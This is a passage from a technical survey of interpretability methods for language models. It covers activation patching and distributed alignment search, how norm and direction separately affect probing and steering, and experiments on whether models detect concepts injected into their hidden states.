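A difference of means or a probe can supply the direction to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023, learns the direction from how patching along it affects the output. To find a direction for grammatical number, the researcher first writes a simple algorithm that decides whether the subject is plural and then chooses the verb form. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm gives the answer that should follow if the plural decision came from the source and everything else from the base. DAS then adjusts d by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, so that patching along d makes this answer more probable. It can also find several directions at once by learning a rotation of the whole space.

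The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new input pairs on which the patched model gives the algorithm's answer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers generally treat a high score as sufficient evidence that the model implements the algorithm. This inference is risky because distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that affect the model's output, and a direction can do that for several reasons.

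### The dispute over subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can create a pathway that the model does not normally use. The paper's toy network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2 times the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected, because it changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always zero, so the third alone normally determines the output.

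Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant coordinates, turns the state (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, the same as if the third coordinate had been patched. In the formula, d·Δ is 4/√2, which comes entirely from the disconnected coordinate, and w·d is 2/√2, which comes entirely from the dormant one. Their product, 4, is the change in the output, even though patching either coordinate alone has no effect.

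Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right completion is "Mary". An earlier analysis found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it to select the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name position in that block's internal vector and another in the residual stream after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the log odds of the right name, and how often the model then chose the wrong one.

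| What they patched | Reduction in log odds | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that vector | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

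Patching the whole feed-forward vector made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction in it cut the log odds of that name by almost half. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, which the block's output matrix ignores. This part is easy to find because the matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768 and so ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. In the residual stream, no direction is ignored by all later components, so the researchers instead removed the part that three important later heads can't read. Removing it made little difference to the effect of patching there.

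The block could instead contain two real representations of name position whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they argue that such a direction should exist in almost every feed-forward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They even found one with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They connect the illusion to fact editing, in which a small change to one weight matrix makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and they showed that many edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction with a large disconnected part.

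#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the inventors of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a disconnected part is no sign of an illusion, since inputs naturally move states along directions that the next matrix maps to zero. In the toy network, even the third coordinate's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a large component that does not affect the output. The output depends only on movement along (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) along that vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with just this part, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject (0, 0, 1), the one direction that everyone agrees is correct.

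The general point is sound, but the calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the patch then produces the full 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should widen the gap, but it closes the gap. Rescaling does the same for the illusory direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. In the feed-forward block, which has 768 output dimensions, the drop from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent is informative.

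Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2 per cent accuracy as a failure to find any structure. A reduction in log odds can look large when behaviour doesn't change. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent roughly halves the log odds. But that example starts near an even split, whereas GPT-2's average log odds were about 3.5, which is odds of 33 to 1. Reducing the log odds by 46.7 per cent brings the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large reduction for one component of a larger circuit.

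The objection to the factual recall experiments is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only replaces "Paris" with "Rome" is weak evidence about how a model stores locations.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, reached an accuracy of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the feed-forward vector, and concluded that the feed-forward vector contains hardly any information about name position. The two sides disagree about whether an effect that appears only under a learned patch is an illusion or a fact about the network's geometry.

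### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the table above, the DAS direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7 against 123.6 per cent), although Makelov and colleagues considered that direction faithful. Such results are common. On CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In another 2024 study, a sentiment direction scored 109.8 per cent, where whole-state patching scores exactly 100. If a larger effect were better evidence that a model represents a concept, these results would imply that one direction represents the concept better than the complete state that contains it.

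Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this happens. Suppose d₁ to dₙ are perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each dimension. Adding their effects gives

(w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + … + (w·dₙ)(dₙ·Δ) = w·Δ

because the left side is the dot product of w and Δ in rotated coordinates. To first order, the effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the rest moves the output back.

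In their example, the state changes by Δ = (1, 0), entirely along the concept, and the gradient is w = (1, 1).

| What is patched | d·Δ | w·d | Effect | Movement of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | | | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Concept direction, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Best direction, (0.92, 0.38) | 0.92 | 1.31 | 1.207 | (0.85, 0.35) |
| Remainder, (−0.38, 0.92) | −0.38 | 0.54 | −0.207 | (0.15, −0.35) |

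Patching along the best direction has a larger effect than patching along (1, 0) because it also moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, which affects the output but does not change with the input. The best direction therefore does not isolate the concept any better than (1, 0) does. The remainder cancels the movement along the second coordinate. If w is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe. The same geometry can therefore produce an effect where whole-state patching has none, and can also inflate a real effect.

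The largest possible effect depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. If d lies between them at an angle φ from Δ, its effect is ‖w‖‖Δ‖ cos φ cos(θ − φ), which is greatest when d is halfway between them. For one pair of inputs,

largest effect ≈ ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

If the angle θ between w and Δ is below 90 degrees, the largest effect of patching any single direction, divided by the effect of patching the whole state, is ½(1 + 1/cos θ). This ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees and grows without limit as θ approaches 90. For many pairs, the calculation uses the symmetric part of the average of the matrices wΔᵀ. Its diagonal entries sum to the average effect of whole-state patching, and its largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect of any single direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked these first-order results with the proof assistant Lean.

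The excess also depends on the choice of coordinates when rescaling them leaves the network's output unchanged. In the example, multiplying the second coordinate of every state by 10 changes w to (1, 0.1) and reduces the largest effect to 1.002. Dividing that coordinate by 10 instead raises the largest effect to 5.5. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 in every case.

#### The training objective

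Whether a method finds the inflated direction depends on its training loss. DAS normally minimizes −log p, where p is the probability of the source's answer. This loss keeps falling until p reaches 1, so it rewards DAS for exceeding the effect of patching the whole state. A squared-error loss with the total effect T as its target is lowest when the patch's effect equals T.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment and geography, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started at the readout, where whole-state patching gives exactly T. They counted each task in each model as a case, and 1,168 cases had enough data and a clearly positive T. With the usual loss, DAS ended above T in 1,103 of them, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. With the squared error and the same starting directions, the median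 distance from T was 3 per cent.

The theory described the readout well. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change of the state and the direction the output responds to was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the formula predicts a maximum effect of about 3.3 times T. In the models that don't cap their logits, predictions from this angle were typically within 2 to 6 per cent of the largest effect the researchers could find. Across three models in the same family, that effect grew by 24 to 41 per cent relative to T from the smallest model to the largest.

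An excess could also arise legitimately if the source state contains a second concept with the opposite effect, because patching in the first concept alone would then have a larger effect than patching in the whole state. CausalGym's number-agreement pairs often change the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" and "minister", so the noun might be such a second concept. The researchers therefore made pairs that differed only in number. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, which rules out the noun as the cause, but not every other feature of a plural form.

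#### Inside the network

In the middle layers, Tanyel and Ayvaz had to measure the effect of whole-state patching at each site (one region of a sentence at one layer). In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched one other region in the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of T.

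Much of the excess came from changes in attention. A patch can make the last token attend more to the patched token, which increases the patched token's contribution to it. When the researchers fixed all later attention weights at their base-run values, the total excess fell by 58 per cent, while whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its effect.

Using T as the target for the squared error did not solve the problem here, because a single site usually produces only part of T. The learned effect then exceeded that of the whole state by a median of 0.09 T, almost as much as with the usual loss (0.11 T). Using the whole-state effect of the same site as the target removed most of the excess, but this was partly expected because the method was trained to match that effect. A comparison without training gives better evidence. Outside the name task, patching along the difference of means gave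 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole states, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two gave 2.11 times the summed effect.

### CausalGym and a check for learned effects

CausalGym ranked seven methods on 29 tasks in Pythia models, and DAS came first. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. With the corrected code, probes and differences of means rose to about the level of whole-state patching on the 19 tasks, but DAS remained above it.

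They then rebuilt the benchmark in six models and measured whole-state patching at the sites where DAS scored best. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at those sites, and this excess accounted for its entire lead. Because the lead came from effects that the complete state does not produce, the ranking does not show that DAS finds the representations with the most causal influence. CausalGym's own control, which subtracts a method's score on arbitrary labels, supports this conclusion. By this measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of nine model sizes.

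Other published conclusions held up. CausalGym had traced how Pythia-1B carries information from "no" to "ever", and whole-state patching had its largest effects along the same route. The sentiment direction that had scored 109.8 per cent scored 114.7 per cent in a new run, but the uncertainty interval ran from 85 to 137, so patching the direction may not have a larger effect than patching the whole state.

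Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, alone and in combination with one other region of the layer, and use the larger effect of the site as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the learned direction.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

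They also recommend repeating the patch while holding attention fixed. The table shows results, as multiples of T, for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it".

| Site | Whole state (reference) | DAS | DAS, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
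| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Whole-state patching ranks "sweet" at layer 2 above "cherished" at layer 10, while the DAS column alone makes "cherished" seem far more important. Nearly all of the excess at "cherished" depends on changed attention. At the readout, none of it can, because no attention follows.

The check measures the size of an effect and can't show that a direction is the right one. Two directions can have the same effect as the whole state and still differ, as the difference of means and the gradient do. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction, since a site may need other sites to produce its full effect. In the middle layers, the reference includes only the last token of each region and at most one other region, so it misses effects that need three or more regions together.

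### States that no input produces

Patching is supposed to show how a model normally works, but it may put the model in a state it never normally reaches. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, every input produces a state of the form (x, 0, x), but the patch produces (3, 2, 1). The second coordinate affects the output only because the patch makes it nonzero.

Small patches don't avoid the problem. Patching along one direction moves the state by at most the length of Δ, so the patched state can still have a typical norm. Whole-state patching inserts a state that the model produced, but the other tokens' states come from a different run. This mismatch may be why patching two words of a film review had a larger effect than changing the entire input.

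*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions produce states outside the model's normal range. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore those directions. Others activate hidden pathways, and the paper concludes that any departure that later layers don't ignore could do so. It proposes a training penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones, but the penalty worked only in simple settings and also suppresses harmless departures. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so a detector for those that succeed for the wrong reason can't be tested against known answers.

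### How flexible a patch may be

Patching along d uses the same vector to read the difference between two states and to write it into the base state. This can fail when a concept needs different vectors for reading and writing. In the earlier example, "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), so a text with one unit of each has the state (2, 1) and a text with neither has (0, 0). Patching from the second state into the first along (1, 0), to remove only "cat", replaces the first coordinate and gives (0, 1). Reading "cat" from that state with (1, −1) gives −1 instead of 0. The correct result is (1, 1), which requires reading the difference with (1, −1) and writing it along (1, 0).

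A general linear patch allows this. It reads with a vector r and writes along a vector s, where r·s = 1:

h′ = h + (r·Δ)s, with effect ≈ (w·s)(r·Δ)

This freedom also makes it easier for a patch to connect directions that are separate in the model. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), patching along a single direction has an effect of at most 0.5. A linear patch with r = (1, 0.1) and s = (0, 10) has an effect of 10, and more extreme choices of r and s can make the effect arbitrarily large.

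In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained such a patch on Pythia-1B to make the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, a rule that no competent speaker of English follows. Under this rule, "the woman" would take "are". The patch rotated the state and applied a general linear map to only two coordinates. It had a strong effect on new sentences because one direction in the model separates the genders, another controls the number of the verb, and the patch connected them. The two directions were perpendicular in the learned plane, but not when the researchers trained a patch on ordinary number agreement.

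A more plausible rule had the same flaw. To add 27 and 64, a model might store whether the last digits produce a carry. Patching that variable from "18 and 11", which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations could not find such a variable, but the more flexible patch changed answers this way. The geometry again showed two perpendicular directions. Ablating the plane containing them lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needs it, although other components may have compensated.

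Whole-state patching would reveal the gender rule, because a state from "the woman" should leave the verb singular. It helps less with the carry, because the complete state from "18 and 11" pushes the model towards 29, while the correct result under the algorithm is 81. The check Tanyel and Ayvaz propose works best when the desired answer is the same as the source's answer. For a variable inside a longer calculation, researchers need other evidence, such as ablation or the geometry of the learned plane.

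#### Nonlinear patches

The scale code in small recurrent networks shows that a fixed linear patch can miss a real representation. A more flexible patch transforms the state with any invertible map, linear or not, swaps some of the new coordinates, and transforms the state back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that this makes the test too easy to pass. Under a few assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some invertible map aligns the two. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every layer has, for each possible answer, a state that leads to it. The map can then work like a lookup table, sending each combination of swapped values to a state that happens to produce the required answer.

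In practice, such maps succeeded even when the network could not do the task. The researchers tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The two smallest never learned the task, but nonlinear maps still aligned them with an algorithm for it. The maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy in models with random weights. A random network has no algorithm for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied it. The accuracy of rotations followed the 410-million-parameter model's performance much more closely during training, though it was sometimes higher.

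As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly, so a restriction to linear maps may exclude few real representations. But Sutter and colleagues object that this restriction assumes part of the answer to how the network stores its concepts, which is what researchers want to find out. Testing a map on new material does not require assuming linearity. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had memorized how to handle particular names.

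## Experiments that change direction and norm separately

Steering usually changes both the direction and the norm of a hidden state. Patching does too, because the source and base states rarely have exactly the same norm. To find out which change matters, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

### Probes on the norm alone

The simplest such experiment needs no intervention. For each concept, Aparin and Gaintseva trained separate linear probes on the hidden state h, the unit vector h/‖h‖ and the norm ‖h‖. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their four datasets cover truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) for sentiment. The table gives some of the probes' accuracies in per cent.

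| Model and concept | Hidden state | Unit vector | Norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truthfulness | 81.6 | 81.1 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sentiment (SST-2) | 92.0 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, truthfulness | 70.1 | 70.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, sentiment (IMDB) | 75.4 | 74.5 | 51.1 |

Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching to unit vectors never lowered accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy using the norm alone was between 45.2 and 57.9 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

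Gemma is the most informative case because its norms varied widely and still predicted almost nothing about the three concepts. At the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the model, the standard deviation of the norm was about 53 per cent of its average. In the other six models it was only 6 to 9 per cent, so a norm-only probe had little variation to use. (Pooling all tokens gives far larger figures, mainly because of the first token.) The same kind of probe would directly test the claim that norms reveal reasoning.

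A linear probe on the norm alone can only apply a threshold, so it would miss a concept that makes some states unusually long and others unusually short. The unit vector can also keep information about the norm. The states (100, 0) and (100, 50) have norms of 100 and 112, and their unit vectors, (1, 0) and (0.89, 0.45), also differ. When one component is constant and nonzero, the norm can be calculated from the direction. The case against the norm therefore depends more on norm-only probes failing than on unit-vector probes succeeding.

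The norm does slightly better for parts of speech. Vardhan and Teja probed Pythia-410M for these, where guessing gives 16.7 per cent. The norm alone reached 33 to 40 per cent in layers 0 and 4 and 33 per cent in the last layer, but only about 19 per cent in the layers between. Probes also scored lower on unit vectors than on full states, for example 81.5 against 93.2 per cent at layer 12. Losing the norm's information probably doesn't explain this gap, since the norm alone barely beat guessing there. A more likely reason is that unit vectors have much smaller coordinates, so a probe needs larger weights to separate them, and common training methods penalize large weights. Multiplying every unit vector by the average norm would remove this problem.

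### Steering at a fixed angle

The norm may matter to the model's output even if it doesn't encode the concept. To test this, Aparin and Gaintseva split each hidden state into its part along a concept direction s and the rest. Let c be the cosine similarity of h and s, and let v be the unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to s. Then

h = ‖h‖(c s + √(1 − c²) v)

The steered state has a chosen angular score γ in place of c, and a chosen multiple β of the original norm:

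h′ = β‖h‖(γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

For example, if s is (1, 0), the state (3, 4) has an angular score of 0.6. Setting γ to 0.8 and β to 1 gives (4, 3), which has the same norm, 5. Keeping γ at 0.8 and raising β to 1.2 gives (4.8, 3.6), which is 20 per cent longer than (4, 3) but has the same angle to s.

They applied this formula to every token at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model. They then measured the change in the intended behaviour, such as the share of positive continuations, and the model's perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so a higher value means worse predictions. The table gives averages over all models and datasets, with perplexity as a multiple of its value without steering.

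| Angular score γ | Perplexity, same norm | Perplexity, norm +20% | Concept effect, same norm | Concept effect, norm +20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 points | +0.84 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 points | +6.02 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 points | +7.33 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 points | +4.83 points |

The paper's main result comes from the last row, where the longer state lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The longest of the four norms tested gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 evaluations. But a model whose perplexity is 83.5 times its normal value is as useless as one at 151.8 times. The concept effect was also weaker in that row than at a score of 0.3, where steering raised perplexity much less and the norm made almost no difference. Aparin and Gaintseva describe the effect of the norm on the concept as small, which is true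 in percentage points, but at a score of 0.7 the gain of 1.4 points is 40 per cent of the original effect.

They suggest that a longer state has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. This explanation is doubtful because β multiplies the concept and everything else by the same factor. There is a more direct account. Each block F receives a normalized copy of the state, so

βh + F(Norm(βh)) = β(h + F(Norm(h))/β)

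The final normalization cancels the β in front, so lengthening every state by 20 per cent has the same effect on the output as leaving the states alone and dividing the output of every later block by 1.2. After strong steering, those blocks receive inputs unlike any in training, and their outputs may do more harm than good. If so, weakening those outputs should help. After weak steering, the inputs are nearly normal, so weakening the outputs should do slight harm. At a score of 0.1, perplexity did rise slightly, from 1.10 to 1.12 times its normal value.

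The same reasoning applies to ordinary steering by addition. Aparin and Gaintseva also added a different multiple of s to each token's state, so that every state reached the same angular score. This leaves the part perpendicular to s unchanged and multiplies the norm by √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²). A state that starts perpendicular to s becomes 40 per cent longer when it reaches a score of 0.7. At high scores, this method raised perplexity much less than rotation at a constant norm, as expected from the trend in the table.

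In general, preserving the norm did not determine how well steering worked. When the researchers added the same vector to every token's state, restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference. Rotating every state by the same angle also preserved the norms, but did far more damage at high strengths. Adding a fixed vector rotates states with large norms less than states with small norms, so the two methods distribute the change differently among tokens even if they reach the same average score.

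Another test held the norm and the concept score fixed and rotated the perpendicular part of the state, v. A rotation of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by 22 to 23 per cent. Most of the information a model needs about a text is in v, so a good steering method has to leave it unchanged.

These steering results come from one layer in each model, three concepts, and directions found by difference of means. The best norm may differ at other layers, where more or fewer blocks follow.

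### Rotations and rescalings of equal distance

Vardhan and Teja compared the two kinds of change without a concept direction. A rotation of 10 degrees and a change in length of 10 per cent aren't obviously comparable, so they matched the Euclidean distance δ that each one moves the state. Multiplying h by α moves it by |1 − α|·‖h‖, which gives

α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

A rotation by an angle θ towards a perpendicular unit vector v gives the state ‖h‖(cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · v), where ĥ is the direction of h. Its squared distance from h is

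‖h‖²((1 − cos θ)² + sin² θ) = 2‖h‖²(1 − cos θ)

Setting this equal to δ² gives

cos θ = 1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)

If a state has norm 20 and each change moves it a distance of 5, rescaling it changes its norm to 15 or 25, and rotating it changes its direction by 14.4 degrees.

They changed every token's state in each of layers 8 to 15 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, either rotating it in a random direction or rescaling it to be randomly longer or shorter. They measured the prediction loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, which is normally 4.107. They also tested subject-verb agreement on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and it normally passes 89.5 per cent.

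| Distance δ | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Agreement, rescaling | Agreement, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | | |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | | |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At a distance of 1, rotation increased the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. But rescaling had the larger effect on agreement. At a distance of 5, it lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for rotation. Vardhan and Teja conclude that the direction of a state mainly guides attention, while its norm controls how intensively the model processes grammar.

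#### The loss result

Much of the difference in loss follows from normalization, which makes a change in norm affect the input to later blocks less than a rotation over the same distance. Suppose a state has norm 20 and the next block adds a perpendicular update of norm 4. Increasing the state's norm to 21 before the update changes the final direction by about half a degree, whereas a rotation over the same distance immediately turns the state by 2.9 degrees.

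The distances were also equal only at the start. With δ set to 5, by layer 15 the rotated states were 35.9 units from their normal values and the rescaled states were 12.7 units from theirs. By the final layer, these distances had grown to 123.8 and 38.9. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this growth contributes to the difference in loss, but they interpret it as evidence that the network processes the two kinds of error differently.

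Using random rotations also affects the size of the result. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the perpendicular part of a state by 0.2 radians. Rotating it towards random directions raised perplexity by 15 to 21 per cent, while rotating it towards directions in which hidden states normally vary most raised perplexity by 32 to 43 per cent, although they tried only two cases of each kind. Rotations towards directions that the model uses could therefore be more harmful than those in the table, and might also affect agreement more.

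#### The agreement result

The agreement scores are harder to explain. At a distance of 10, rotation raised the loss to about 11.2, higher than the 10.8 that would result from giving equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. Yet the model still gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in 77 per cent of pairs. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, so damage that affects both equally cancels out in the comparison.

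Damage from rescaling may not cancel between the two sentences. If the experiment lengthened the states of one sentence and shortened those of the other, the sentences' probabilities could fall by different amounts for reasons unrelated to grammar. Rescaling the states of both sentences by the same sequence of factors would test this explanation.

Vardhan and Teja instead propose that the norm encodes parse depth, the number of grammatical links between a word and the root of its sentence. In "The dogs run", the root is "run", "dogs" has depth 1 and "The" has depth 2. The correlation between norm and depth was 0.142, which is statistically very clear, but depth accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in the norm (0.142 squared). Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126. Random changes to the norm weaken its correlation with anything, and a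 rotation leaves the norm unchanged by definition, so this contrast is not evidence that the model uses the norm to keep track of sentence structure.

#### The repair experiments

Vardhan and Teja tested how each kind of damage spreads by restoring parts of the computation to their normal values while leaving the perturbation in place. The table shows how much of the added loss each restoration removed at a distance of 5.

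| Repair | Damage from rotation | Damage from rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Normal attention outputs | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Normal LayerNorm outputs, layers 8 to 15 | 13.7% | 29.9% |

They interpret this as evidence for two pathways, with rotation acting mainly through attention and rescaling mainly through LayerNorm. But the two repairs overlap. Pythia's attention and feed-forward blocks take their inputs from LayerNorm, so restoring all of the LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 also restores the attention and feed-forward outputs in those layers.

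As expected, the larger repair removed more damage than the smaller one for rescaling, but it removed less for rotation. This may be because feed-forward blocks partly correct a rotated state, and the larger repair prevents this correction. In either case, the results can't distinguish an attention pathway from a LayerNorm pathway. The damage that remained after the larger repair must have travelled in the residual stream, since every block in those layers had normal inputs.

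#### Other models

The loss result held in two other models and reversed in a third. At a distance of 2, rotation did 23.2 times as much damage as rescaling in Pythia-410M, 56.8 times as much in Pythia-1.4B and 32.7 times as much in OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama-1.1B, rotation did about a fifth as much damage as rescaling. The results of the attention repair were less consistent. In OPT-1.3B, it removed more of the damage from rescaling (34.4 per cent) than from rotation (27.0 per cent), the opposite of the result in Pythia.

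Vardhan and Teja suspect that TinyLlama differs because it uses RMSNorm, while the other models use LayerNorm. But both kinds of normalization cancel a change of length, so this difference does not obviously explain a reversal. TinyLlama also differs from the other models in other ways.

The fixed distance could explain the reversal. A distance of 2 is a tenth of the norm of a state with norm 20, but it equals the full norm of a state with norm 2. Rescaling the shorter state by that distance either doubles it or erases it, while rotation turns it by 60 degrees. The paper gives typical norms of 15 to 25 for Pythia-410M but none for TinyLlama, so the reversal may only reflect shorter states. The problem can also occur in Pythia at the largest distance tested, 20, where shortening a state of norm 15 means multiplying it by −0.33, which reverses its direction.

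Making the distance proportional to each state's norm would make the models comparable. With δ = ε‖h‖, the formulas become α = 1 ± ε and cos θ = 1 − ε²/2, and neither depends on the norm. For example, an ε of 0.25 gives a 25 per cent change in length or a rotation of 14.4 degrees.

### Injected concepts and norm-matched controls

The distinction between norm and direction also matters in research on whether language models can report changes to their own hidden states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025. A researcher takes the hidden state for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average state for unrelated words. The researcher then adds a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's states during a conversation and asks the model whether it detects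 an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms.

A "yes" to the question about injection is weak evidence on its own, because the injection may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After adjusting for the model's usual preference for "no", the paper reports an apparent accuracy of 97.3 per cent for strong injections at the first layer. But the same injections raised the score of "yes" by 3.19 logits on the question about injection and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

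Another possibility is that the model reacts to any sufficiently large disturbance. Researchers test this with the same control they use for steering, a random vector of the same norm.

Adding a random vector of the same length as a control can also match the changes in the hidden state's norm and angle. Suppose the vector being tested is perpendicular to the hidden state and five times as long. Adding it makes the state 5.1 times as long and turns it by 79 degrees. A random vector of the same length changes the norm and angle by nearly the same amounts, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to any given state. The main remaining difference is the direction of the new state.

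#### What the 2026 controls found

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this control in a task that avoids yes-or-no answers. The prompt listed ten labelled words, and the researchers added a vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The added vectors were three to six times as long as the original states, depending on the model. The table gives percentages for labels 0 to 9 in order.

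| Model | Concept vector, correct label | Random vector, correct label | Random vector, any label | No injection, any label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 6.7 | 24.9 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

The researchers tested 600 random directions in 180,000 trials per model. Random vectors as long as the concept vectors did not make any model more likely to report an injection. If the models were detecting any large disturbance, both kinds of vector would have increased reports.

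Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, got a similar result with a different method. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about it. When the prompt included a document about how models might detect such changes, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Random noise of the same norm barely changed it. Injection had almost no effect on factual questions with clear answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Some of the effect may therefore reflect general uncertainty.

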